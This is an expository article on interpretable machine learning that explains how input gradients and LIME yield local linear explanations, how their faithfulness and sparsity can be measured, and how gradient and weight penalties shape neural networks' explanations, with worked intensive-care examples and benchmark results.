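# Faithfulness of sparse local linear explanations of neural network predictions

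## What is a sparse local linear explanation, and when is it faithful?

A local linear explanation describes how a predictive model's output changes near one particular case. It gives each input feature a single coefficient, whose sign shows whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases and whose size shows how fast. The explanation is sparse when only a few coefficients differ from zero, or only a few are large enough to matter, so that a person can read it as a short list. Such lists often accompany the predictions of neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to read directly. In medicine, they are usually used for risk prediction, where a network takes a patient's measurements and returns the probability of an outcome such as death in hospital.

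Suppose a network predicts a 5% risk of death for a patient in intensive care, and the software displays three coefficients with the prediction: lactate +0.8, urine output −0.5 and age +0.3. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.) Each coefficient is the change in log-odds per standard deviation increase in that feature. The log-odds of a risk p is z = log(p/(1−p)), and risk models usually add up effects on this scale. For this patient, z is −2.94. According to these coefficients, if lactate were one standard deviation higher and nothing else changed, z would be −2.14, which is a risk of 10.5%.

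A clinician could take this list to mean that, at the patient's present values, the network's output changes at exactly these rates and does not respond to anything else. The clinician could also take it to mean that the list can be used in place of the network for a somewhat different patient, such as one with much higher lactate. Or it could mean that these three measurements determined the prediction, so the rest of the chart could have been different without changing it much. A list can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, and which senses it is likely to satisfy depends partly on how the software obtained the coefficients.

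### Where the coefficients come from

One way to get a local linear explanation is to differentiate the prediction with respect to the features. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained the prediction for a case x by the gradient of the predicted probability at x, which is the vector of rates at which the probability changes as each feature changes. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the prediction, and the entry's absolute value gives the strength of the effect. For a network with output f, this vector is called the input gradient and written ∇f(x).

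For a large class of networks the gradient is more than an approximation. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs max(0, u), so it is either off or passes u on unchanged. As long as no unit switches, a network of such units is a chain of linear steps and therefore linear itself. The input space divides into regions, and within each of them, as Patel and Montúfar (2024) set out in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, the slope is constant. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, wrote the slope out in closed form. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W₀, W₁ and W₂, and diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ that hold a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the log-odds in a region are

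z(x) = w·x + b, with w = W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀.

But a gradient that describes the network exactly at one point can be wrong a very short distance away, because the regions can be very small. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on about 7,900 credit records and found that the records fell into 7,423 different regions, almost one per record. Of these regions, 98.2% held a single record or only records with the same outcome, and they considered the coefficients in such small regions questionable.

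The other way is to treat the network as a black box and fit a line to its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many perturbed copies xᵢ of the case, runs the network on each, gives more weight to the copies that lie closer to the case, and looks for the linear model g that minimises

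Σᵢ π(xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + Ω(g), with π(xᵢ) = exp(−D(x, xᵢ)²/σ²).

Here D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a model with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for any other, which limits the explanation to K features. Since the exact solution is intractable, LIME first picks K features with the lasso and then estimates their coefficients by weighted least squares.

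The lasso, which Tibshirani (1996) proposed in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, is a linear regression method that minimises the squared errors while holding the sum of the absolute coefficients below a bound. Equivalently, one can add an L1 penalty, λ(|β₁| + … + |β_d|), to the squared errors, which is the form that appears in *S-LIME* (2021). The penalty can make coefficients exactly zero. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same fixed amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.2, coefficients of 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares, multiplies all four by a common factor, so even the smallest never reaches zero. In Tibshirani's example, on men with prostate cancer, the lasso kept three of eight predictors. The lasso also shrinks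 the coefficients it keeps, a distortion that LIME's second step removes. The result depends on units, because a volume measured in litres has a coefficient a thousand times larger than the same volume in millilitres, so features are usually standardised first.

In the original formulation, g takes a string of ones and zeros that marks whether each word or image patch is present. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) notes that LIME's default software divides numerical features, such as clinical measurements, into bands before fitting. A coefficient for lactate then compares one band of lactate values with the others and is not a rate of change. The discussion below covers fits to the numerical values themselves.

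Understood that way, the gradient and the fitted line are closely related. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, approximate the network by a linear model around the case, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the error they minimise. If the neighbourhood is normal noise around x and the fit matches slopes, the solution tends to the gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. They also proved that for any linear explanation that is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood over which its worst error is at least that of the best single linear model for the entire input space. An explanation can therefore be called best only for a stated neighbourhood. In practice the methods disagree a good deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature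 Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three senses of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. This definition is hard to apply because there is no independent record of the reasoning to compare the explanation with. Researchers use proxies instead, but according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. For a list of coefficients, the three readings of the patient's list above correspond to three computable quantities.

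**Pointwise accuracy** is agreement with the input gradient at the case. If c is the vector of coefficients, with zeros for unlisted features, the error is

‖c − ∇f(x)‖,

the ordinary distance between the two vectors. An untruncated gradient has perfect pointwise accuracy by construction.

**Neighbourhood fidelity** concerns changes of a stated size. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, measure it as

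E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn from a chosen neighbourhood of x,

so that lower is better. They point out that a gradient depends only on the network and the case, and has no setting that would adapt it to a wider neighbourhood. They also report a "point-fidelity", which shrinks the neighbourhood to x itself. Despite the name this is no test of pointwise accuracy, since it compares two outputs and no slopes: any coefficients whatever will pass, given the right intercept.

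**Sufficiency** is the degree to which the listed features fix the prediction. If S is the set of listed features, X a random patient and t a tolerance, the list is sufficient at level δ when

Pr[ |f(X) − f(x)| ≤ t, given that X agrees with x on S ] ≥ δ.

This version suits a predicted risk, for which *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) likewise requires the prediction to stay almost the same with high probability. For a classifier, the condition is that the class stays the same. The formula does not include the coefficients, so reversing every sign in a list does not change how sufficient it is. Sufficiency does depend heavily on the list's length. The full set of features is trivially sufficient and larger sets generally do better, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) notes, so Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021),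 in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, look for the simplest subset that still gives a strong guarantee.

One also has to decide how the unlisted features vary. One can draw them from their distribution among patients who share the listed values, or draw them without regard to those values. The definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) does not rule out the second option. The two options agree when the features are independent, but laboratory values seldom are.

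Claims of faithfulness usually concern only one of these properties. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used no more than ten features for any prediction, and LIME recovered over 90% of the features the models used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features when the model is sparse. But the experiment did not test the coefficients, or show what happens when a network uses dozens of features and the explanation can list only three.

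### Two lists for one patient

Suppose now that near the invented patient the network computes

z = −2.94 + 0.8·L − 0.5·U + 0.3·A + 2·max(0, B − 0.5),

where L, U, A and B are the changes in lactate, urine output, age and bilirubin from the patient's values, in standard deviations. (Bilirubin rises when the liver fails.) The last term is a single ReLU. It is off for this patient, and switches on when bilirubin is half a standard deviation higher.

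The input gradient is 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0, which gives the list that the software displayed, without bilirubin. A least-squares line fitted over normal noise of one standard deviation in every feature gives a different answer. The ReLU is active in 31% of that neighbourhood, so the best coefficient for bilirubin is 2 × 0.31 = 0.62. Limited to three features, the fitted list keeps lactate, bilirubin and urine output, and drops age.

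To judge sufficiency, we assume that the hospital counts a risk under 10% as low, that the unlisted features vary independently as they do among patients, and that this patient's age and bilirubin are average. The middle rows give root-mean-square errors in log-odds.

| Test | Gradient list: lactate, urine output, age | Fitted list: lactate, bilirubin, urine output |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the input gradient | 0 | 0.69 |
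| Error for noise of 0.1 standard deviations | below 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Error for noise of 1 standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Chance that the risk stays low when unlisted features vary | 81% | 99% |

The gradient list is exact at the point and nearly exact for small changes. It is poor for large ones, and in about one case in five the feature it omits would have moved the patient out of the low-risk group. The fitted list is more accurate than the gradient list for large changes but less accurate at the point and for small ones. Its intercept puts the patient's own risk at about 7% instead of 5%, which causes most of its error in the second row. Both lists are calculated correctly. The measured fidelity also depends heavily on the width. Plumb and colleagues measured fidelity with noise of 0.1 on standardised features, and a test at that setting would not detect the missing bilirubin.

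A clinician might well also prefer the fitted list because liver failure is a familiar danger in intensive care. That preference is a judgement of plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what experts expect, and it is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users perform better, even though they reveal nothing about how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and the table supports this.

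A faithful explanation can still be wrong about patients, because the network it describes may have learned a poor rule. A faithful coefficient of −0.5 for urine output can be interpreted as a causal effect only under assumptions that, according to Sarpong and Commey, authors rarely state.

### The scale of the prediction

The coefficients so far have been in log-odds, but software may equally report them for the risk itself or for its logarithm. Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1−p), and that of log p is 1−p. By the chain rule,

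∇p = p(1−p)·∇z and ∇log p = (1−p)·∇z.

At p = 0.05 the two factors are 0.0475 and 0.95, so lactate's log-odds coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.038 on the risk scale (3.8 percentage points per standard deviation) and 0.76 on the log-risk scale. At p = 0.5 the factors are 0.25 and 0.5, and the coefficient becomes 0.20 (20 percentage points) and 0.40. The network's response to lactate is the same for both patients in log-odds, but for the second patient it is more than five times larger in risk and about half as large in log-risk. A small coefficient on the risk scale may therefore reflect only a low risk.

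The choice of scale also affects neighbourhood fidelity. When lactate increases by one standard deviation, the network's prediction for the first patient rises from 5% to 10.5%. A straight line on the risk scale gives 8.8%, while a straight line in log-odds matches the network exactly. For the patient at 50%, the risk-scale line gives 70% and the network gives 69%.

Within one patient the factor is common to all features, so their order and their ratios survive any of these conversions.

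### How sparse is a list?

A network's gradient seldom contains exact zeros, so counting its non-zero entries is of little use. In *The Neural LASSO*, Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with an L1 penalty on the input gradient. For each case, they counted the features whose gradient was at least a tenth of the largest one, then averaged the counts over cases to get the effective number of features. This measure is easy to interpret, but it ignores everything below the threshold.

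Two other measures use all the coefficients. Sort the d absolute values from smallest to largest as c₁, …, c_d, and write ‖c‖₁ for their sum and ‖c‖₂ for the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

Gini coefficient = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/‖c‖₁)·(d − k + ½)/d,

Hoyer sparsity = (√d − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂)/(√d − 1).

Hoyer sparsity and the Gini coefficient are both 0 when all coefficients have the same nonzero magnitude. When only one coefficient is nonzero, Hoyer sparsity is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features.

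Suppose an explanation has ten features, with coefficients of size 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and seven zeros. The effective number is 3, the Gini coefficient 0.76 and Hoyer sparsity 0.72. If each zero is replaced by 0.07, just under a tenth of the largest coefficient, the effective number is still 3, but the Gini coefficient falls to 0.51 and Hoyer sparsity to 0.50. These small coefficients matter because if all seven minor features shift by one standard deviation in the harmful direction, they add 0.49 to the log-odds, almost as much as urine output does alone.

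Multiplying every coefficient of a case by the same factor leaves all three measures unchanged, so they are the same for log-odds, risk and log-risk. It does change the sum of absolute values, so training can lower an L1 penalty on the gradient just by making the network respond less to every input, without making the gradient any sparser.

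## How does penalising weights differ from penalising gradients?

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the input gradient is w for every patient, so an L1 penalty on the gradient is the same as the lasso's penalty on the weights, as Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. In a network with hidden units, however, each feature reaches the output through many weights, and their contributions can cancel or drop to zero. The network's explanations can therefore be short even if none of its weights are zero, or long even if most of them are.

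### The 2017 loss

Ross and colleagues wrote both penalties into a single loss. For a case with features x and true class y, a network with parameters θ that assigns probabilities ŷ to K classes has the loss

L = H(y, ŷ) + λ_θ‖θ‖₁ + λ_∇‖∇ₓH(1/K, ŷ)‖₁.

The term H(y, ŷ) is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the class that occurred. A predicted risk of 5% costs 0.05 if the patient survives and 3.0 if the patient dies. The term ‖θ‖₁ is the weight penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the parameters. (Ross and colleagues call it weight decay, a name that most authors keep for a penalty on the squares.)

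The last term is the gradient penalty. H(1/K, ŷ) is the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution in place of the true class, which equals minus the average log probability over the classes. It is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability and grows as the prediction becomes more certain. The penalty adds up the absolute values of this cross-entropy's derivatives with respect to each feature, and does not use the patient's actual outcome.

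The constants λ_θ and λ_∇ set the strengths of the weight and gradient penalties, and no network in the experiments used both. Ross and colleagues chose λ_∇ indirectly, by fixing the ratio between the cross-entropy and the gradient term at the start of training, because the raw size of the gradient term depends on details such as whether the software sums or averages over features. They differentiated the average log probability because it worked better in practice than the probabilities or the log-odds. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports that for a related penalty, summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

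### Differentiating through a gradient

A weight penalty adds almost no computation to training, since the derivative of |w| is just the sign of w. A gradient penalty adds more because it already contains a derivative, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the parameters. Ross traces the technique to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation".

For each batch of patients, the software runs the network forward to get the predictions, then backpropagates from H(1/K, ŷ) to the inputs to get the gradient to be penalised. It sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries and adds the cross-entropy. It then differentiates this total with respect to each parameter by backpropagating through all of the earlier steps, including the first backward pass. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary backpropagation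 through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward and backward passes end to end.

Etmann also counted the multiplications by weight matrices, which take up most of the time. With L layers of weights, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 of them per step, and training with a gradient penalty generally needs 5L − 2. The networks that Ross and colleagues trained on patient data had hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, so L is 3 and the count rises from 5 to 13. The extra computation hardly matters for networks this small, but it does for large image networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second differentiation when the penalty is on the gradient's squared length. It uses one ordinary backward pass to find the gradient's direction, and another that uses the change in the loss over a short step in that direction. Neither penalty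 affects the computation needed for a prediction after training.

In a ReLU network, the input gradient is constant within each linear region, so a penalty on it jumps whenever a change in the parameters switches a unit on or off for some patient. Between jumps, the gradient depends on the weights but not on the biases, which only determine where units switch. Etmann shows that if the penalty applies to a linear output such as the log-odds, its derivative with respect to every bias is zero, so the derivative doesn't indicate whether moving a unit's threshold would shorten a patient's explanation. Etmann found that averaging over a batch smooths the jumps enough for training to work, but demonstrated this on a toy problem with one input.

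### Absolute values before and after the sum

A ReLU network with one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, computes

f(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and its gradient is a sum over the units that are active at x:

∇f(x) = Σ aⱼwⱼ, over all j with wⱼ·x + bⱼ > 0.

The weight penalty sums the absolute values of every aⱼ and every entry of wⱼ. The gradient penalty, applied here to f itself, sums the products aⱼwⱼ over the active units and then takes absolute values, so contributions of opposite sign cancel and inactive units have no effect.

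Consider a network with two features and two hidden units,

f(x) = ½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

All four first-layer weights are 1 or −1, so a reader of the weights would conclude that both features matter to both units. The gradient depends on where the patient lies:

| Position | Active units | f(x) | ∇f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > \|x₂\| | both | x₁ | (1, 0) |
| x₂ > \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ only | ½(x₁ + x₂) | (½, ½) |
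| x₂ < −\|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ only | ½(x₁ − x₂) | (½, −½) |
| x₁ < −\|x₂\| | neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

Wherever x₁ exceeds |x₂|, the two contributions of x₂ cancel exactly and the explanation has one nonzero entry. At the point (1, 2), only one unit is active, so nothing cancels and the gradient is (½, ½).

If all the training patients lie in the region where x₁ exceeds |x₂|, a single unit ReLU(x₁) fits them as well as the original network. Its weight penalty is 2, against 5 for the original, so a weight penalty would favour it. The gradient penalty constrains a network only at the training points, where it is 1 for both networks, so it does not distinguish them. But for a new patient at (1, 2), the simpler network predicts 1 and the original predicts 1.5, and their explanations differ too.

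In the table, the L1 size of the gradient is also 1 for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), so the penalty alone does not favour the shorter explanation, (1, 0). As in the lasso, sparsity comes from balancing the penalty against the fit to the data, so a coefficient goes to zero when keeping it would improve the fit by less than it would increase the penalty.

Sparse weights can also produce a dense gradient. Suppose each of ten hidden units receives a different feature, so that f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀). The first-layer weight matrix is sparse, since 90 of its 100 entries are zero. But for a patient whose ten values are all positive, every entry of the gradient is 1, so the effective number of features is 10.

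### Rescaling a unit

The weight penalty also depends on how a unit's weights are scaled, which can change without affecting the predictions. Because ReLU(αu) = α·ReLU(u) for any positive α, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. *Path-SGD* (2015) noted this, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets it out for networks of any depth. For example, the unit ½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) contributes 2.5 to the weight penalty. Written as 0.05·ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂) it contributes 20.05, and as ReLU(½x₁ + ½x₂) it contributes 2. All three versions give the same predictions and gradient, and therefore the same gradient penalty.

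Training with a weight penalty tends towards the version of a unit with the smallest penalty. Ignoring biases, that penalty is 2√(|a|·‖w‖₁), which is 2 in this example. Because of the square root, one strong unit has a smaller penalty than several weak ones with the same total effect. Splitting the unit into four equal copies, each with a quarter of the effect, would double the penalty to 4. So a weight penalty should tend to remove hidden units, whether or not that removes any features.

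This agrees with what Ross and colleagues saw in their network for sepsis patients. In the first layer, the weight penalty set many more weights to zero than the gradient penalty did, but its zeros seemed to cluster by hidden unit, while those from the gradient penalty clustered by feature. That observation is based on a picture of one set of weights. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) gives firmer evidence for the clustering by hidden unit. It compares the number of units that an L1 weight penalty disconnected with the number expected if training had dropped the same share of connections at random, and chance could not explain the result.

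Small weights do limit the size of the gradient. Multiplying the absolute weights along each route from a feature through a hidden unit to the output, then adding up the products, gives a path norm, which *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) shows is unaffected by rescaling. The L1 size of any patient's gradient cannot exceed this sum, because inactive units and cancellation can only reduce the total. In the two-unit example, the sum is 2 and the largest gradient has size 1. A weight penalty therefore restrains the size of the gradient everywhere, including for patients unlike any in the training data, but it does not make the gradient sparse. In image experiments by Lunk and colleagues, standard weight decay, which penalises squared weights, did not increase the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients.

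### What the gradient penalty does to the predicted risk

For a predicted risk there are two classes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the gradient term of the 2017 loss takes a simple form. The cross-entropy with a uniform guess is

H(½, p) = −½·log p − ½·log(1 − p).

With z for the log-odds, ∇log p = (1 − p)·∇z as before, and similarly ∇log(1 − p) = −p·∇z. Hence

∇ₓH(½, p) = −½·(1 − p)·∇z + ½·p·∇z = (p − ½)·∇z,

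and the penalty is λ_∇·|p − ½|·‖∇z‖₁. It is the L1 size of the log-odds gradient multiplied by the distance of the prediction from 50%. The alternatives that Ross and colleagues rejected multiply the same gradient by other factors:

| Quantity whose gradient is penalised | Factor | At p = 5% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Average log probability (2017) | \|p − ½\| | 0.45 | 0 |

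For the invented intensive-care patient, the log-odds gradient has size 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, so the penalty at a risk of 5% is 0.72·λ_∇. At a risk of 50%, the penalty would be zero however many coefficients there were, although an explanation may be most useful when the prediction is that uncertain. But the network uses the same weights for many patients, so penalties for the others will also affect this patient's gradient.

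Training can thus reduce the penalty either by making the log-odds respond less to the features, which is the intended effect, or by moving predictions towards 50%. In a ReLU network, the penalty affects the biases only in the second way, because small changes in the biases change p but not ∇z.

The effect on a predicted risk can be large. Suppose that 5% of a group of similar patients die, and that the network gives them all the same prediction. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when that prediction is 5%. With a gradient of size 1.6, held fixed, and λ_∇ = 0.3125, the best prediction satisfies

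p − 0.05 = 0.3125·1.6·p(1 − p),

which gives p = 9.2%. A group with a true risk of 95% would likewise get 90.8%. A real network can also reduce its slopes, so the distortion need not be this large, but its direction is clear.

Ross and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that their gradient-penalised networks were less certain. They suggested that either the penalty limits how quickly certainty can change with the features, or the gradient of log p, which equals ∇p/p, becomes too large when p is very small. The second explanation does not hold for two classes if the log-odds gradient stays bounded, because ∇p then shrinks along with p. The factor |p − ½| explains the loss of certainty more directly. But it does not explain why the loss in the sepsis network was much greater for predictions of survival than for predictions of death, since the factor is the same for a risk of 5% as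 for one of 95%. A shortage of deaths in the training data is not the reason, because they had balanced the two classes. Steeper slopes among the survivors could produce such a difference.

The factor also complicates the way they set λ_∇, which was to fix the ratio of the gradient term to the cross-entropy in the untrained network. An untrained network usually predicts close to 50%, where the gradient term is nearly zero. If a prediction later moves from 55% to 5% with unchanged log-odds slopes, the term grows ninefold. The stated ratio can therefore greatly understate the penalty's strength once the network has begun to learn.

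### Removing a feature for every patient

If all the first-layer weights from a feature are zero, no hidden unit receives that feature, so changing it cannot alter the prediction for any patient. Zero gradients with respect to the feature at the training points do not guarantee this.

A gradient of zero at every training point is a much weaker condition than weights of zero, because the network can still use the feature elsewhere. Suppose one hidden unit computes ReLU(B − 4), where B is bilirubin in standard deviations above the mean, no other unit uses bilirubin, and no training patient has a B above 4. The gradient with respect to bilirubin is then zero for all of them, and the unit adds nothing to the gradient penalty. For a new patient with a B of 6, the unit switches on and changes the prediction. A weight penalty would tend to remove this unit, since its weights add to the penalty and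 do not improve the fit.

An ordinary L1 weight penalty is nevertheless a poor way to remove features, because it treats each weight separately. With 50 units in the first hidden layer, 50 weights have to reach zero together. If each were zero with probability 90%, independently of the others, a given feature would disappear only about 0.5% of the time. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore penalised all the outgoing weights of a feature as a group. If vᵢ is the vector of first-layer weights from feature i, a group penalty in its simplest form is

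λ·Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖₂.

The penalty uses the length ‖vᵢ‖₂ without squaring it, so it can push whole vectors to zero, much as the lasso does with single numbers. Scardapane and colleagues trained with ordinary gradient steps, which seldom land exactly on zero, so they had to set small weights to zero at the end.

Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, obtained exact zeros during training. After each gradient step their algorithm multiplies vᵢ by

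max(0, 1 − c/‖vᵢ‖₂),

where c is the step size times the strength of the group penalty. With c = 0.2, a feature with weights (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and keeps 60% of them, while a feature with weights (0.06, 0.08) has length 0.1 and loses both. Their full method adds an L1 penalty on the individual first-layer weights. They also proved that the weights of irrelevant features converge to zero as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution, and they acknowledge that their algorithm need not find it.

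Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, observe that the group lasso shrinks the weights of useful features too much and tends to select unimportant features to compensate. They instead use penalties that level off for large weights. Rescaling is a problem for group penalties too. If the deeper layers carry no penalty, training can shrink the first-layer weights and enlarge the later ones without changing any prediction. *GRIP2* (2026) also penalises the deeper weights so that the length of vᵢ remains a usable measure of how active a feature is.

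The LassoNet of Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, ties each feature to a single coefficient. The network is the sum of a linear model and an ordinary network g,

f(x) = θ·x + g(x),

where θ now stands only for the linear coefficients. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ‖θ‖₁, under the constraint that every first-layer weight Wⱼₖ from feature j to hidden unit k satisfies

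|Wⱼₖ| ≤ M·|θⱼ|.

If θⱼ is zero, the constraint forces all of the feature's first-layer weights to zero, so the feature drops out of the network. The constant M sets how much non-linearity a feature may have relative to its linear effect. With M = 0, only the linear model remains and the method is the lasso. As M grows without limit, the method becomes an unpenalised network. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 by default.

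After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces θⱼ and the first-layer weights by the values that best trade closeness to the old ones against the penalty, subject to the constraint. It follows from their formulas that a step removes feature j exactly when

|θⱼ| + M·Σₖ|Wⱼₖ| ≤ ηλ,

where η is the learning rate. A feature whose effect is entirely non-linear can therefore survive even if its linear coefficient is close to zero. Training starts from a dense network and raises λ little by little until no features are left. This produces networks of every size for roughly the cost of training one, and the user can choose among them.

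LassoNet leaves the deeper weights unpenalised, so the rescaling argument applies to it as well. In principle, a network could keep the penalty near zero by making θⱼ and the first-layer weights tiny and compensating in later layers. In the published experiments, the method did remove features, and the guarantee does not depend on the sizes of the remaining weights, because rescaling leaves a zero at zero. Accuracy fell when Lemhadri and colleagues retrained a one-hidden-layer network on only the 50 features that LassoNet had selected. On smartphone sensor data with 561 features, it was 84.9%, compared with 85.3% using all of them. On recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, it fell from 95.3% to 88.5%.

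### Sparsity that varies by patient

LassoNet and the group penalties produce global sparsity, meaning that they select one set of features for all patients. Ross and colleagues wanted networks that are "locally sparse without being globally sparse", so that each patient's explanation uses few features but those features can differ between patients. Ross argues that judging a feature's relevance once for all cases makes little sense when a network is non-linear, because many features matter only in certain contexts.

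Suppose that a hospital's patients fall into ten groups, and that a different set of three measurements determines the risk in each group, with no measurement shared between groups. An accurate network needs all 30 measurements, plus whatever identifies the groups. A global method that kept only three would fail for nine groups. If it kept all 30, its penalty would not discourage a gradient with 30 non-zero entries for each patient. A gradient penalty can in principle reduce this to three non-zero entries per patient while the network stays accurate, because it penalises only the features that the prediction is sensitive to at that patient's values.

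A feature's absence from a list also means different things under the two kinds of sparsity. When training has removed bilirubin from the whole network, a laboratory error in bilirubin cannot affect any prediction, and the hospital can stop measuring it for this purpose. Bilirubin may still be related to death, because another measurement can carry the same information. When bilirubin is missing only from one patient's gradient, the network may still respond to it after a moderate change, as it did for the invented patient.

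## What happened when networks were trained with a gradient penalty?

Ross and colleagues tried the gradient penalty on six datasets and compared it directly with a weight penalty on four of them. They knew of no earlier study of how a weight penalty affects a network's local explanations.

One dataset was synthetic, and one came from intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organ failure. The other four are standard benchmarks. The Adult Income task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The newsgroups task is to tell posts in an atheist discussion group from posts in a Christian one, based on which of 5,000 words they contain. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. For both, the features are the raw pixel values.

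For the four datasets without images, Ross and colleagues trained three versions of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units: one with no penalty, one with a weight penalty and one with a gradient penalty. All three used dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of the first layer at each training step. Logistic regression, with and without an L1 penalty, served as a baseline. For the images, they trained convolutional networks of six and nine layers, with and without a gradient penalty, but none with a weight penalty.

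The weight penalty's strength was 0.0025 for the sepsis networks and 0.0005 for the others. For the gradient penalty, the starting ratio of cross-entropy to gradient term was 1:2 for the synthetic data, 3:4 for sepsis, 1:100 for newsgroups and 1:10 for the rest. Ross and colleagues report only one strength per penalty and dataset, and do not explain how they chose it. This limits the comparison, because a stronger penalty shortens explanations but eventually reduces accuracy. With one strength for each, a penalty is clearly better only where it gives shorter explanations and its predictions are at least as good.

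The main performance measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a risk model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not change if they all moved closer to 50% but kept the same order. Each entry in the table gives the AUC on held-out data, or the accuracy for the two image datasets, followed by the effective number of features.

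| Dataset (features) | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, L1 | Plain network | Weight penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (49) | 0.498; 32 | 0.498; 5 | 0.943; 8 | 0.961; 5 | 0.994; 2 |
| Adult Income (89) | 0.904; 13 | 0.905; 10 | 0.905; 35 | 0.910; 15 | 0.910; 9 |
| Sepsis (47) | 0.809; 29 | 0.807; 23 | 0.708; 35 | 0.816; 27 | 0.827; 20 |
| Newsgroups (5,000) | 0.891; 1,789 | 0.798; 38 | 0.900; 4,167 | 0.862; 269 | 0.820; 35 |
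| MNIST (784) | – | – | 99.3%; 408 | – | 99.1%; 166 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | – | – | 80.9%; 1,472 | – | 79.3%; 1,432 |

The gradient and weight penalties produced different kinds of sparsity. On all four datasets that allow the comparison, the gradient-penalised network had the fewest effective features and the weight-penalised network had the smallest weights. In the sepsis networks, for example, the absolute weights summed to 740 without a penalty, 360 with the gradient penalty and 32 with the weight penalty. On Adult Income, though, a logistic regression with ten features came within 0.005 of the best AUC, so neither penalty could add much.

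### The synthetic task

Ross and colleagues designed the synthetic data to have a known correct explanation that changes from case to case. Each case has 49 features drawn from a normal distribution and belongs to one of six regions. Six of the features each mark one region, and the feature for the case's own region is raised by 10. Each region also has its own pair of relevant features, and the class is positive when the two have the same sign. Since neither feature is informative alone, logistic regression does no better than chance.

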